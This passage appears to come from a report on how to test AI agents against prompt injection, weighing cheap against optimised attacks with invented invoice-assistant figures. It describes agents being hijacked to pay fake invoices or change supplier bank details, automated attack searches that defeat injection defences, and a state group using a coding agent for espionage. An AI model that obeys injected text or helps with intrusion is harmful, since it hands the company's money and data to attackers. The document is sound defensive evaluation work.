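Attackers also respond to defences, so one year's records partly reflect what that year's defences let through. According to Verizon, criminals are moving to text messages and phone calls as people become more wary of email. In simulated attacks on employees, phone messages and calls succeeded 40% more often than emails. Employers run these simulations, so the figure doesn't measure what criminals earn, but it shows why they might switch.

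The same thing could happen with agents. In an invented example, a criminal can reach 50,000 agents and earns $50 from each success. A generic text costs $500 to prepare and an optimised one costs $20,000. The developer has recorded only generic attacks and then trains the model on them. The training helps a lot against generic texts and a little against optimised ones.

| | Generic text | Optimised text |
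|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the training | 0.5% | 1% |
| Successes | 250 | 500 |
| Profit | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| Success rate after the training | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Successes | 25 | 450 |
| Profit | $750 | $2,500 |

Before the training, the generic text is more profitable, and the criminal uses it to hijack 250 agents. After the training, a forecast based on past attacks would predict 25 hijacks. But the optimised text is now more profitable, and a criminal who switches to it hijacks 450 agents. More customers lose money even though the model has improved against both kinds of attack.

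The criminal could also deceive people instead. If that would earn $3,000 for the same effort, the criminal will give up on agents after the training, and hijacks will fall to zero. The same improvement could therefore lead to more attacks or to none, depending on how much criminals can earn elsewhere. They can evidently earn plenty from deceiving people now, which probably protects agents more than any lack of skill among criminals does.

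That protection will weaken if companies pass more of their email and invoices to agents, because fewer people will be left to make the mistakes that criminals now rely on. A criminal who wants a company's money will then have to get past its agent, even if fooling a person would have been easier.

### Attackers who don't need to make a profit

Fraud complaints come from people who have lost money, usually to financially motivated attackers. If a spy copies a government's files, the government has no lost payment to report to IC3. The complaints therefore contain very little information about espionage or sabotage, and correcting them for unreported fraud wouldn't add any.

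Breach records are somewhat better. In Verizon's data, state-linked groups were involved in about 15% of the breaches for which it could classify an outside attacker. The records that Verizon added in bulk this year may have raised that share, but it is still too high for most large organisations to ignore.

The break-even calculation also works differently for these attackers. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop, succeeds 1% of the time and can be used against only one organisation. An attacker who had to start again after each failure would spend an average of $2 million per success. No fraudster would pay that for a $140,000 invoice, but an intelligence agency might consider it cheap for lasting access to a foreign ministry. A threat model for such an attacker should start from a budget and how many failures the victim would notice, rather than from the number of agents the attack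 can reach, which hardly matters.

The best-documented case of such an attacker using AI is an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data, while the AI carried out most of the steps in between. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk attackers did. The group stood out because it had built software around the model that let the AI run one stage after another without waiting for instructions.

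That software only has to be built once, and afterwards each extra target takes much less human work. Herley's distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks depended on the hours of labour that each carefully chosen victim required. The espionage group reduced those hours while still choosing its targets carefully. If criminals acquire similar tools, tailored attacks could become common for reasons that would not appear in past fraud data.

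Google Threat Intelligence Group has also reported that groups linked to China and North Korea use AI to look for software flaws. One group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Google also reported that a suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Some attackers were trying out AI tools on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which Google takes as a sign that they wanted to make their attacks more reliable before using them. These tests are evidence of the private rehearsal that fraud and breach reports can't show, although they targeted ordinary software.

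In all of these operations, the attackers used AI as a tool. The accounts don't describe a state group hijacking its victim's agent. But they are evidence that such groups have the patience, money and technical ability to do so, so a water company or ministry that gives an agent access to sensitive systems should assume that they might.

Past incidents are even less help in predicting catastrophic attacks, in which a single success would do more damage than years of ordinary fraud. Suppose agents have been in wide use for three years without such an attack. If the chance of one were 63% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Even after ten years without one, an annual chance of 26% would be just as hard to rule out. These calculations also assume that the chance stays the same each year, which is unlikely while agents and attackers are both becoming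 more capable.

Nagaraj and Lee therefore concentrate on what an agent can do. They prove that monitoring cannot substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible, but they assume that no review can stop the harmful action before it takes effect. Where a person can hold a payment or a command for an hour, that assumption fails and monitoring is useful again. Their argument for removing dangerous abilities is stronger because it doesn't require any estimate of the attacker. If a utility doesn't let its email assistant send commands to the pumps, neither a bored teenager nor a foreign intelligence service can use the assistant to control them.

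## Choosing how to weight cheap and costly attacks

The company with the invoice assistant could avoid most of the danger by not letting the assistant make payments, but then the company would have little reason to use it. If the assistant can make payments, the company has to test it and decide how much each grade of attack should count in the result. Count weighting weights each grade by how many attacks of that grade arrive, and loss weighting uses the damage those attacks do.

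The argument for concentrating on cheap attacks has three premises:

1. Most attacks that an agent meets will take little effort.
2. A test should predict how much harm the agent will suffer in use.
3. The attacks that arrive most often do most of the harm.

Anyone who accepts all three premises should test mostly with generic attacks and give optimised ones very little weight. Each premise is partly true, but harm follows frequency much less closely than the argument requires.

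### Will most attacks be cheap?

Records of fraud emails and planted web pages support this premise for now, with the gaps already described. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning debated the same question before AI agents existed, and their debate helps show how much we can conclude from the premise.

Researchers had found that tiny changes to an image could make a program mislabel it, and by 2018 well over fifty papers on defences had adopted much the same rules, under which the attacker received a random image and could alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

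They also found that a defence against subtle attacks can fail against crude ones. The best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits held up well against small changes, but failed completely when they freely altered unimportant pixels in the background. Drawing random lines across the digits also caused errors, after a median of six tries. They urged researchers not to neglect simple, likely attacks, and praised earlier work on a spam filter that could handle deliberate misspellings, because spammers were really using them.

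Apruzzese and colleagues looked for sophisticated attacks among real incidents. A public database of AI incidents contained no case that involved adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, or gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. An attacker normally needs access to the model's internals to compute gradients. A security company then gave the researchers data from its phishing-website detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the rest, the ones they examined used decades-old tricks.

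But that sample probably left out the best attacks. If an attacker has successfully optimised a page, the detector should be confident that it is harmless, so the page wouldn't be among the uncertain cases. The old tricks clearly still caused trouble for a modern detector, but the data are weak evidence that nobody was using better ones.

The complaint about costs is more convincing. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human labour. Most attack papers counted queries to the model instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Some newer work includes costs. *Robustness, Cost,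 and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns a cost to each change a phisher might make and gives the phisher a limited budget.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They concluded that the six attacks researchers study most, such as corrupting a model's training data or copying the model, were all relevant in practice. But research papers often assumed that attackers could get more data and make more queries than real systems would allow. The survey excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about today's agents.

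Those older systems differ from agents mainly in how much access attackers have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither see the internals of a network intrusion detector nor query it freely, so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit. This argument, though good for an intrusion detector, applies poorly to an assistant built on a model that anyone can rent.

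Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers Apruzzese and colleagues by pointing out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared the two approaches on 80 pairs of agent tasks, and the method that used only the model's answers did much better than the one that used gradients. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, researchers have gradually moved towards attacks that don't need gradients, which are more practical. So real attackers may well not compute gradients, but they could still refine an attack before using it.

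The comparison of the two approaches also partly supports the other side. Attacks optimised on small open models failed to transfer to leading models such as GPT-5, so a criminal can't always develop an attack on a free model and then use it on a leading one.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft's attacks on its own products. The testers found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, partly because an attacker can combine weaknesses in different parts of a system. This supports the view that attackers don't need advanced mathematics, but it doesn't mean that low-effort attacks are safe to ignore or easy to stop. The testers studied each system before attacking it, so their attacks used simple techniques but were tailored to the target.

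The premise is therefore mostly right if "cheap" refers to what the sender spends, but much less reliable if it means easy to resist, because a criminal can copy a well-tested text. The mix of attacks may also change as attackers adapt.

### Should a test predict harm?

A company choosing between two finished products mainly wants a forecast. A developer who can still change the product also wants to find its weaknesses before criminals do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these uses of an attack test. One successful attack, however unusual, proves that a weakness exists. Measuring how often attacks succeed requires a defined set of attacks.

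The best argument for testing with strong attackers is that weak ones miss serious flaws. Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested are meant to keep an agent focused on its user. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside content. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An automated search, in which a language model suggested changes to the attack text, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

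Developers can also use strong attacks to measure improvement, since an attack has to beat the old model often to show how much better the new one is. *SecPO* (2026) describes a new way of training models to resist injection and compares the result with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model that Nasr and colleagues also tested. An adaptive attacker given 800 attempts succeeded in 78.8% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the new model. Some of the gain may come from the newer base model.

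Results from strong attacks can also set an upper limit on how often weaker ones succeed. An attacker who can optimise a text can always send the generic version instead, so optimised attacks should succeed at least as often as generic ones. Gilmer and colleagues call the opposite result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test. If an agent resists optimised attacks better than generic ones, the search for a good attack has probably failed.

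The limit is only as reliable as the search for the best attack. By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 defences against altered images were weaker than first reported. A success rate of 20% against the best attack a tester can find doesn't rule out a better attack.

Apruzzese and colleagues would argue that any attack succeeds if the attacker has enough resources, so a defender learns little from a failure against an unlimited attacker. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, wouldn't call a defence truly secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. A partial defence is less valuable when more targets share it, because an attacker can use the effort spent breaking it against all of them.

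Predicting harm is still the right aim for the company, but a good prediction requires a success rate for every grade of attack that could do serious damage, including those the company expects to see only rarely.

### Does harm follow frequency?

BEC's share of losses is much larger than its share of complaints, so harm clearly doesn't follow frequency alone. The harm from a grade of attack depends on how many attacks arrive, how often they succeed and what each success costs:

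expected loss = Σ n·p·v

The sum runs over the grades of attack, with n the number of attacks, p the probability that one succeeds and v the victim's loss when it does. (In the earlier profit formula, v was the attacker's gain.)

In this invented example, a large company must choose between agents A and B. It expects 100,000 attacks in a year.

| | Generic | Tailored | Optimised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
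| Attacks | 97,000 | 2,900 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Loss per success | $500 | $20,000 | $500,000 | |
| A's failure rate | 0.1% | 5% | 60% | |
| B's failure rate | 0.5% | 2% | 20% | |
| A's failures | 97 | 145 | 60 | 302 |
| B's failures | 485 | 58 | 20 | 563 |
| A's losses | $48,500 | $2,900,000 | $30,000,000 | $32,948,500 |
| B's losses | $242,500 | $1,160,000 | $10,000,000 | $11,402,500 |

A fails 302 times and B 563 times, so a test weighted by count scores A higher. But A loses about $33 million and B about $11.4 million. Generic attacks make up 97% of all attacks but cause less than 1% of A's losses. A developer who wanted a good score on a count-weighted test would build something like A.

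B would still be the better choice without the optimised attacks, which are the hardest to count. A would then lose about $2.9 million and B about $1.4 million, because B is also better against tailored attacks. The estimate of $500 for each successful generic attack could be much too low, since every incident takes staff time and may upset a supplier. But the cost would have to be about $56,000 per incident before A became the better choice.

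The company can also work out how common optimised attacks must be to matter on their own. Suppose there are no tailored attacks and a share q of all attacks are optimised. The expected loss per attack is then

A: 0.1% × $500 × (1 − q) + 60% × $500,000 × q = $0.50(1 − q) + $300,000q

B: 0.5% × $500 × (1 − q) + 20% × $500,000 × q = $2.50(1 − q) + $100,000q

A saves $2 on each generic attack, and B saves $200,000 on each optimised one. B therefore becomes the better choice once q, the share of attacks that are optimised, passes about 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the real share, but the company only has to judge whether it is above or below that figure.

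The threshold is so low because an optimised success costs a thousand times as much as a generic one here. If it cost $5,000, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,000, and at $500 it would be about 1 in 100. More effort doesn't always mean more damage. When a mass mailer buys an optimised text and uses it to collect $500 from each victim, the calculation should combine the high success rate with a loss of $500, not $500,000. The loss depends on what the attacker wants and what the agent can do, so the company should estimate it separately from the grade.

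Older work on machine learning includes similar break-even calculations, usually with equal costs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three image classifiers. One, trained to withstand altered images, was better than an ordinary classifier only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was not the best choice at any level of attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are.

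*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) makes a more general calculation, comparing an ordinary model with a robust one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. It assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, less than one percentage point below the ordinary model's. Raff and colleagues also consider the cost of training a robust model, and advise most companies against building one.

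If an error caused by an attacker costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same formula instead favours the robust model, even if its accuracy falls to about 47%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. In their example of a loan approved in error, an honest borrower may return the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. Their advice to most companies therefore depends on attacks being very rare, or on cheaper protection outside the model, such as a second check before money leaves the account.

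### Success rates that mean the same thing

A and B can be compared only if their failure rates come from the same kind of test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that disagreements about how well a defence works are often about the threat model. The paper's own attacker knows the defence and optimises against it, which the paper describes as the standard assumption in this research. A buyer could use a rate from such a test in the optimised column, but it would greatly overstate how often the agent fails against mass mailings.

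Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way to make the assumptions explicit. They write mainly about jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model comply with a harmful request, but their definition also suits agents. A *probabilistic threat model* specifies:

- the success criterion, meaning exactly which behaviour counts as a successful attack
- the goal distribution, meaning how often attackers pursue each goal
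- the conditions, meaning what the attackers know, what resources they have and what limits they work under.

For the invoice assistant, success might mean that the assistant pays an invoice the company doesn't owe or queues one for payment. The goals might be 90% small payments and 10% large ones (invented figures). The conditions might allow each attacker one email, with no rehearsal and no knowledge of the assistant's instructions. The measured success rate then estimates a definite probability, and testers can compare two agents by estimating it for both.

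Published comparisons often fail this requirement. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreaking method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the new method got 392 responses to each harmful request, while the older one got only one. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful about 98% of the time. The new method may have been better, but those two success rates don't show that it was.

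They also tested repetition on its own by sending each of the original harmful requests 50 times to an older Llama model, with its answers set to vary a lot. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model. The two studies judged success differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone seems to have achieved most of what the elaborate methods did. A tester comparing skilled and unskilled attackers should therefore give both the same number of attempts.

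Mistakes by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = T·α + F·(1 − α)

where T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F is the share of failed attacks that the judge mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that two systems with the same true rate of 50% could have measured rates of 46% and 60%, even if the judge was right 80% of the time about each.

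The formula is especially awkward for count weighting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge for agents A and B recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 0.5% of failures as successes.

| | True rate, A | Measured rate, A | True rate, B | Measured rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic attacks | 0.1% | 0.59% | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| Optimised attacks | 60% | 54.2% | 20% | 18.4% |

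B's true failure rate against generic attacks is five times A's, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only 1.6. For optimised attacks, the measured rates are close to the true ones. False alarms distort the measured rates most when real successes are rare, so count weighting gives the most weight to the rates that are hardest to measure.

A probabilistic threat model doesn't determine how to weight the grades, so the company still has to supply n and v. An attacker's resources are part of the model's conditions, so generic, tailored and optimised attacks each need their own threat model. The model also counts each success equally, whether it costs $500 or $500,000.

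### Three rules for choosing

The company can often estimate v from the payments an agent is allowed to make. The number of attacks of each grade is much harder to estimate, and the main rules for choosing an agent differ in how they deal with that uncertainty.

Under the expected-loss rule, the company uses its best estimate of each n and chooses the agent with the lowest total. This rule uses all the available information but doesn't account for how bad an unlucky year could be. A certain loss of $500,000 and a 1% chance of losing $50 million have the same expected value, but a company with $10 million in the bank would survive the first and might not survive the second.

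Under the worst-case rule, only the strongest attack counts. The strictest version tests whether any attack succeeds, so it can't separate A from B, because both sometimes fail. A more useful version compares how often the strongest attack tested succeeds against each of them. This requires no estimate of how many attacks will arrive, which helps when past records are a poor guide. But it is a poor way to forecast failures. If all 100,000 attacks in the example succeeded as often as the optimised ones, A would fail 60,000 times instead of 302.

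Looking only at the strongest attack can also lead to a bad choice. Gilmer and colleagues found that many defences against altered images increased errors on ordinary ones, which helped attackers who submitted ordinary images and hoped for a mistake. Suppose the company considers a third agent, C, whose developer concentrated on optimised attacks. C fails on 15% of optimised attacks, 5% of tailored attacks and 5% of generic attacks.

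Under the third rule, the company lists the mixes of attacks it considers possible, calculates each agent's expected loss under every mix, and chooses the agent whose largest expected loss is smallest. In the next table, the numbers of generic and tailored attacks stay the same, while the number of optimised attacks could be anything from 10 to 400.

| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
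| Number of failures | 302 | 563 | 5,010 | A |
| Expected loss | $32.9 million | $11.4 million | $12.8 million | B |
| Failure rate against the strongest attack | 60% | 20% | 15% | C |
| Largest expected loss over the plausible range | $122.9 million | $41.4 million | $35.3 million | C |

Under the last rule, the upper end of the range determines the choice. If the range stopped at 150 optimised attacks, B's worst result would be the smallest, at $16.4 million, compared with $16.6 million for C. If the company considers only one distribution, the rule is the same as minimising expected loss. If it considers every conceivable distribution, including one in which every attack is optimised and aims for the largest loss, the choice depends only on the strongest attack. With a range, the company doesn't have to claim more precision about n than it has, but it still has to justify the limits it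 sets.

Nagaraj and Lee use a similar rule for banks, but apply it to types of attacker rather than mixes of attacks. One type wants profit and prefers poorly defended targets. Others, such as a state preparing to disrupt the financial system, care little about cost. Each type chooses its best attack after seeing the bank's defences, and the bank prepares for the type that would leave it with the greatest risk. They conclude that high costs deter most attackers from a well-defended shared system but don't reduce the most extreme risk.

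That conclusion follows largely from including an attacker who hardly cares about cost, which is reasonable for a major bank. A small firm that did the same might spend more on protecting its assistant than it could lose to fraud. The set of attackers should match what the organisation holds and what its agent can do.

In the invented example, the company can reject A because B has a lower expected loss than A however many optimised attacks arrive. Its choice between B and C depends on whether it could plausibly face more than about 157 optimised attacks in a year.

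## Turning the estimate into a test plan

A company can't settle a choice like the one between B and C without a range for each grade of attack and a failure rate to go with it. For the company with the invoice assistant, the work goes in this order:

1. List what the assistant can read and do.
2. Name the likely attackers and what each would gain.
3. Set a range for the number of attacks of each grade.
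4. Choose tests for each grade, and add legitimate messages.
5. Set the pass marks before testing.
6. Decide which events will make the company test or estimate again.

The company's figures are all invented.

### What the assistant can reach

The assistant reads incoming email, attachments and supplier records. It can send replies, pay invoices of up to $50,000 each without approval, and update a supplier's bank details. The last permission is easy to overlook and may be the most dangerous. A criminal who gets the assistant to change one account number doesn't need to send a fake invoice, because the company's next payment to that supplier will go to the criminal.

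*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, including its memory, its tools, the other agents it works with and the outside software it depends on. These layers make a useful checklist. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is nearly true by definition, but it is a good reason to go through every layer. For example, a filter on incoming email won't detect a hostile instruction hidden in a tool's description.

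An attack on an agent's memory or records may do its damage weeks later. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers tests attacks that build up over several sessions, so the company has to write such tests itself. In one such test, an email on Monday could ask the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, and the test would run until after the next payment to that supplier.

### Attackers and ranges

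| Grade | Likely sender | Sender's gain per success | Company's loss per success | Messages reaching the assistant per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Mass mailer who wants any payment | $1,000 | $2,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| Tailored | Fraudster who has studied the company's suppliers | $20,000 | $40,000 | 10–100 |
| Optimised | Fraudster who has rehearsed on the same model, or bought a text from someone who has | $20,000 | $40,000 | 1–50 |

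The gains are half the losses because the sender has to pay people to move the money. The company can estimate the generic range from its mail logs. For the tailored range, it can start with the attempts its finance staff remember and allow for the ones nobody noticed.

The company has no records of optimised attacks, so it must reason from the attacker's profit. If a search for a good wording costs $500 and each success brings in $20,000, the search pays for itself when one message in 40 works. The company can't assume that attackers won't try this, so it sets a wide range. A defence supplier would add a row for spies, whose damage doesn't depend on the payment limit.

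### Tests for each grade

Generic tests should be copies of messages that criminals have sent recently. The best are those that got past the company's mail filter, because these are what the assistant receives.

Someone also has to check that each message asks for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a jailbreaking study. Complying with only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline, and complying with the other two would have broken no rule. A carelessly collected set of fake invoices could include ordinary advertisements, and the assistant would get credit for not paying even though those messages never requested payment.

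For the tailored tests, someone who knows the accounts department should write messages about real suppliers and projects. The assistant should receive them in a copy of the mailbox, where it can look up these details.

For the optimised tests, red teamers attack a copy of the assistant with the same model, instructions, tools and filters. They should fix the search effort in advance, for instance at 500 rehearsals per attack. They should count only the finished attacks, because counting drafts would lower the measured failure rate. They should develop the attacks on some tasks and measure them on others, as CAISI did.

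In all three grades, testers can check the payment log and supplier records to see whether an attack succeeded, which is more reliable than asking another model to judge. People should still read a sample of the runs, because the tests themselves may have bugs. CAISI had to fix various bugs in the standard scenarios of AgentDojo, which was already a leading test framework.

### Dividing the tests between grades

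A grade's share of the tests doesn't have to equal its weight in the result. The weight determines how much the grade's failure rate counts, while the number of tests determines how precisely the company knows that rate. For a fixed total number of tests, the weighted result is most precise when

n_i ∝ W_i·σ_i

where n_i is the number of tests in grade i, W_i is the grade's weight and σ_i is the spread (standard deviation) of its outcomes. If a share p of attacks succeeds, σ is √(p(1−p)). It is zero when attacks always fail or always succeed, and it peaks at 0.5 when half of them succeed.

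Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a short derivation. The variance of the weighted result is the sum of W_i²σ_i²/n_i over the grades. One more test in a grade reduces the variance by about W_i²σ_i²/n_i². If this reduction were larger in one grade than in another, the company could lower the variance by moving a test to the grade with the larger reduction, so the best division makes the reduction equal in all grades.

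Suppose the company's best estimates are 5,000 generic, 50 tailored and 10 optimised attacks a year. The weight of each grade is what the company would lose if every attack of that grade succeeded.

| Grade | Weight (W) | Assumed failure rate | Spread (σ) | W·σ | Share of weight | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $10,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.032 | $316,000 | 81% | 35% |
| Tailored | $2,000,000 | 4% | 0.196 | $392,000 | 16% | 44% |
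| Optimised | $400,000 | 30% | 0.458 | $183,000 | 3% | 21% |

The expected loss is $210,000 a year. With 1,000 tests divided by this rule, the standard error of that estimate is about $28,000. If the company divided the tests in proportion to the weights, only about 32 would be optimised attacks and the standard error would rise to $46,000. An equal split would give a standard error of about $29,000, so a company that doesn't trust its assumed failure rates could split the tests equally here.

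The company needs to know the spread before it can apply the rule, so it has to run a pilot. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that testers learn the spreads from the same samples they use for the estimate, so they have to divide the tests among the kinds of attack in steps, as results come in. Early results can mislead them. If 50 generic messages produce no failures in the pilot, the measured spread is zero and the rule assigns no further tests to the most common kind of attack.

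In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) guard against this problem by adding a fixed amount to every group's estimated spread. On ordinary question-answering tests, their method needed on average 22.9% fewer graded answers than random selection to reach the same precision. But they add 0.75 to a spread that can't exceed 0.5, so the division stays fairly close to one based on group size alone. Attack tests may benefit more from the rule, because failure rates differ so much between grades.

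### Pass marks and the rule of three

The allocation rule makes the overall estimate precise, but it doesn't guarantee enough tests to judge each grade separately. The pass mark for each grade determines the minimum number of tests it needs. Suppose the company can tolerate annual losses of $20,000 from generic attacks and $40,000 from each of the other grades. To set each pass mark, it divides the tolerable loss by the loss it would suffer if every attack of that grade succeeded, using the upper end of the range.

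| Grade | Tolerable loss | Attacks × loss per success | Pass mark | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $20,000 | 10,000 × $2,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Tailored | $40,000 | 100 × $40,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Optimised | $40,000 | 50 × $40,000 | 2% | 150 |

The last column comes from the rule of three. If an agent fails none of n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. An agent with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

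Three hundred clean tests therefore cannot rule out a 1% failure rate. At that rate, 10,000 generic attacks would cause 100 failures and a loss of $200,000, ten times what the company can tolerate. The company needs 3,000 clean generic tests, which is feasible because copying real messages takes little work.

Requiring a perfect score is strict. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% against tailored attacks is well below the 1% mark, but has a 78% chance of failing at least one of 300 tests. The company could instead plan a longer test and allow one failure. The upper bound would then be about 4.7/n, so 500 tests would still keep it below 1%. The company has to choose the number of tests in advance, because the bound no longer holds if it keeps adding tests until the result looks good.

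The tests also have to be independent. In Anthropic's browser test, Fable 5.1 with its full safeguards resisted ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3% per attempt. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If each scenario counts as one test, the upper bound is a successful attack within ten attempts in about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

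### Legitimate messages belong in the test

An assistant that refuses to pay anybody would pass every attack test, so the company also needs a limit on false alarms, such as holding back no more than 2% of legitimate invoices. If it receives 12,000 legitimate invoices a year, staff would have to handle up to 240 held ones. The legitimate messages in the test should include difficult cases, such as a supplier that really has changed banks, an invoice that is overdue, and a warning from the IT department that quotes a prompt injection.

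Anthropic does something similar when it tests how its coding agent handles requests for help with hacking. It runs 61 prompts that the agent should refuse and 61 that it should help with, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.1) refused 90.3% of the harmful requests, compared with 83.6% for Opus 5. But Opus 5 helped with more of the permitted requests, 99.7% compared with 98.4%, which a test of refusals alone would not have shown.

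Filters around a model involve the same trade-off. Anthropic says a wider safety margin gives more assurance that its filters will catch harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. It says it chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### Results by grade, then the average

| Messages | Pass mark | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
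| Generic | 0.1% | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% | Pass |
| Tailored | 1% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | Pass |
| Optimised | 2% | 300 | 60 | 20% | 24% | Fail |
| Legitimate | 2% | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.9% | Pass |

The assistant failed in 1.6% of the 3,800 attacks. Like any pooled rate, that figure depends on the mix of tests, and it doesn't show the one result the company has to act on.

Each harmful action also needs its own result. CAISI's attacks rarely got the agent to steal the user's files, but CAISI warned that such a serious outcome still needed attention. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was easy and highly damaging. Readers couldn't learn either of these things from the 57% average over all five tasks.

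### When the optimised test fails

At the upper end of the range, the assistant's 20% failure rate would cost the company 50 × 20% × $40,000, or $400,000 a year. Reducing that to $40,000 through the model alone would require a failure rate of 2%. The company rents the model, so it probably can't retrain it. The developer might, but a new attack could undo the improvement.

Changing the assistant's permissions is quicker and reduces the loss, though the assistant remains as easy to hijack as before. Suppose a person has to approve every payment above $1,000 and catches nine out of ten fraudulent ones. A criminal who asks for $40,000 now gets it one time in ten, which costs the company $4,000 on average. A criminal who asks for $1,000 avoids the check but gets only $1,000. Even if all the criminals choose the larger sum, the annual loss falls to 50 × 20% × $4,000, or $40,000, which the company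 can tolerate.

The approval rule needs testing as well. A hijacked assistant could split $40,000 into 40 payments of $1,000, so the limit should apply to the total sent to each new account. The approver should see the original invoice and the supplier's record, since a hijacked assistant might describe the payment as routine. The company should also remove the assistant's permission to change bank details, which would cause little disruption because suppliers rarely change banks.

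Google lists user confirmation among the rule-based defences for its office assistant. Gavish explains that Google can update these by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. Training is still worthwhile, especially for a developer with millions of customers, but a payment limit also restricts the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Common mistakes and how they show

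**Old attack collections.** When an attack collection is out of date, a system usually gets a near-perfect score on it and a much worse one on last month's messages. This can happen with collections of injections as well as old phishing emails. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI developer the competition attacks on that developer's models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a later model's good score on those attacks may not extend to new ones.

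**Near-duplicate tests.** Failures cluster, with one template causing most of them. Suppose a tester makes 300 emails from ten templates by changing the supplier's name, and the assistant treats all versions of a template alike. The tester then has only ten independent tests, and if the assistant passes all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Google checks new attacks for duplicates, then generates variants of them to train and test its defences. Variants are useful for training, but all variants of one attack should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the defence has memorised attacks from training.

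When testers select attacks against only some of the models, the ranking changes with the models they choose. Suppose models X and Y each fail on 100 of 1,000 candidate texts, with only ten texts in common. If testers keep only the 100 that work on X, then X fails on all of them and Y on ten, although the two are equally vulnerable. Testers should spend the same effort attacking each model and group the results by the model used to develop each attack, because attacks found against strong models transfer better, as CAISI notes.

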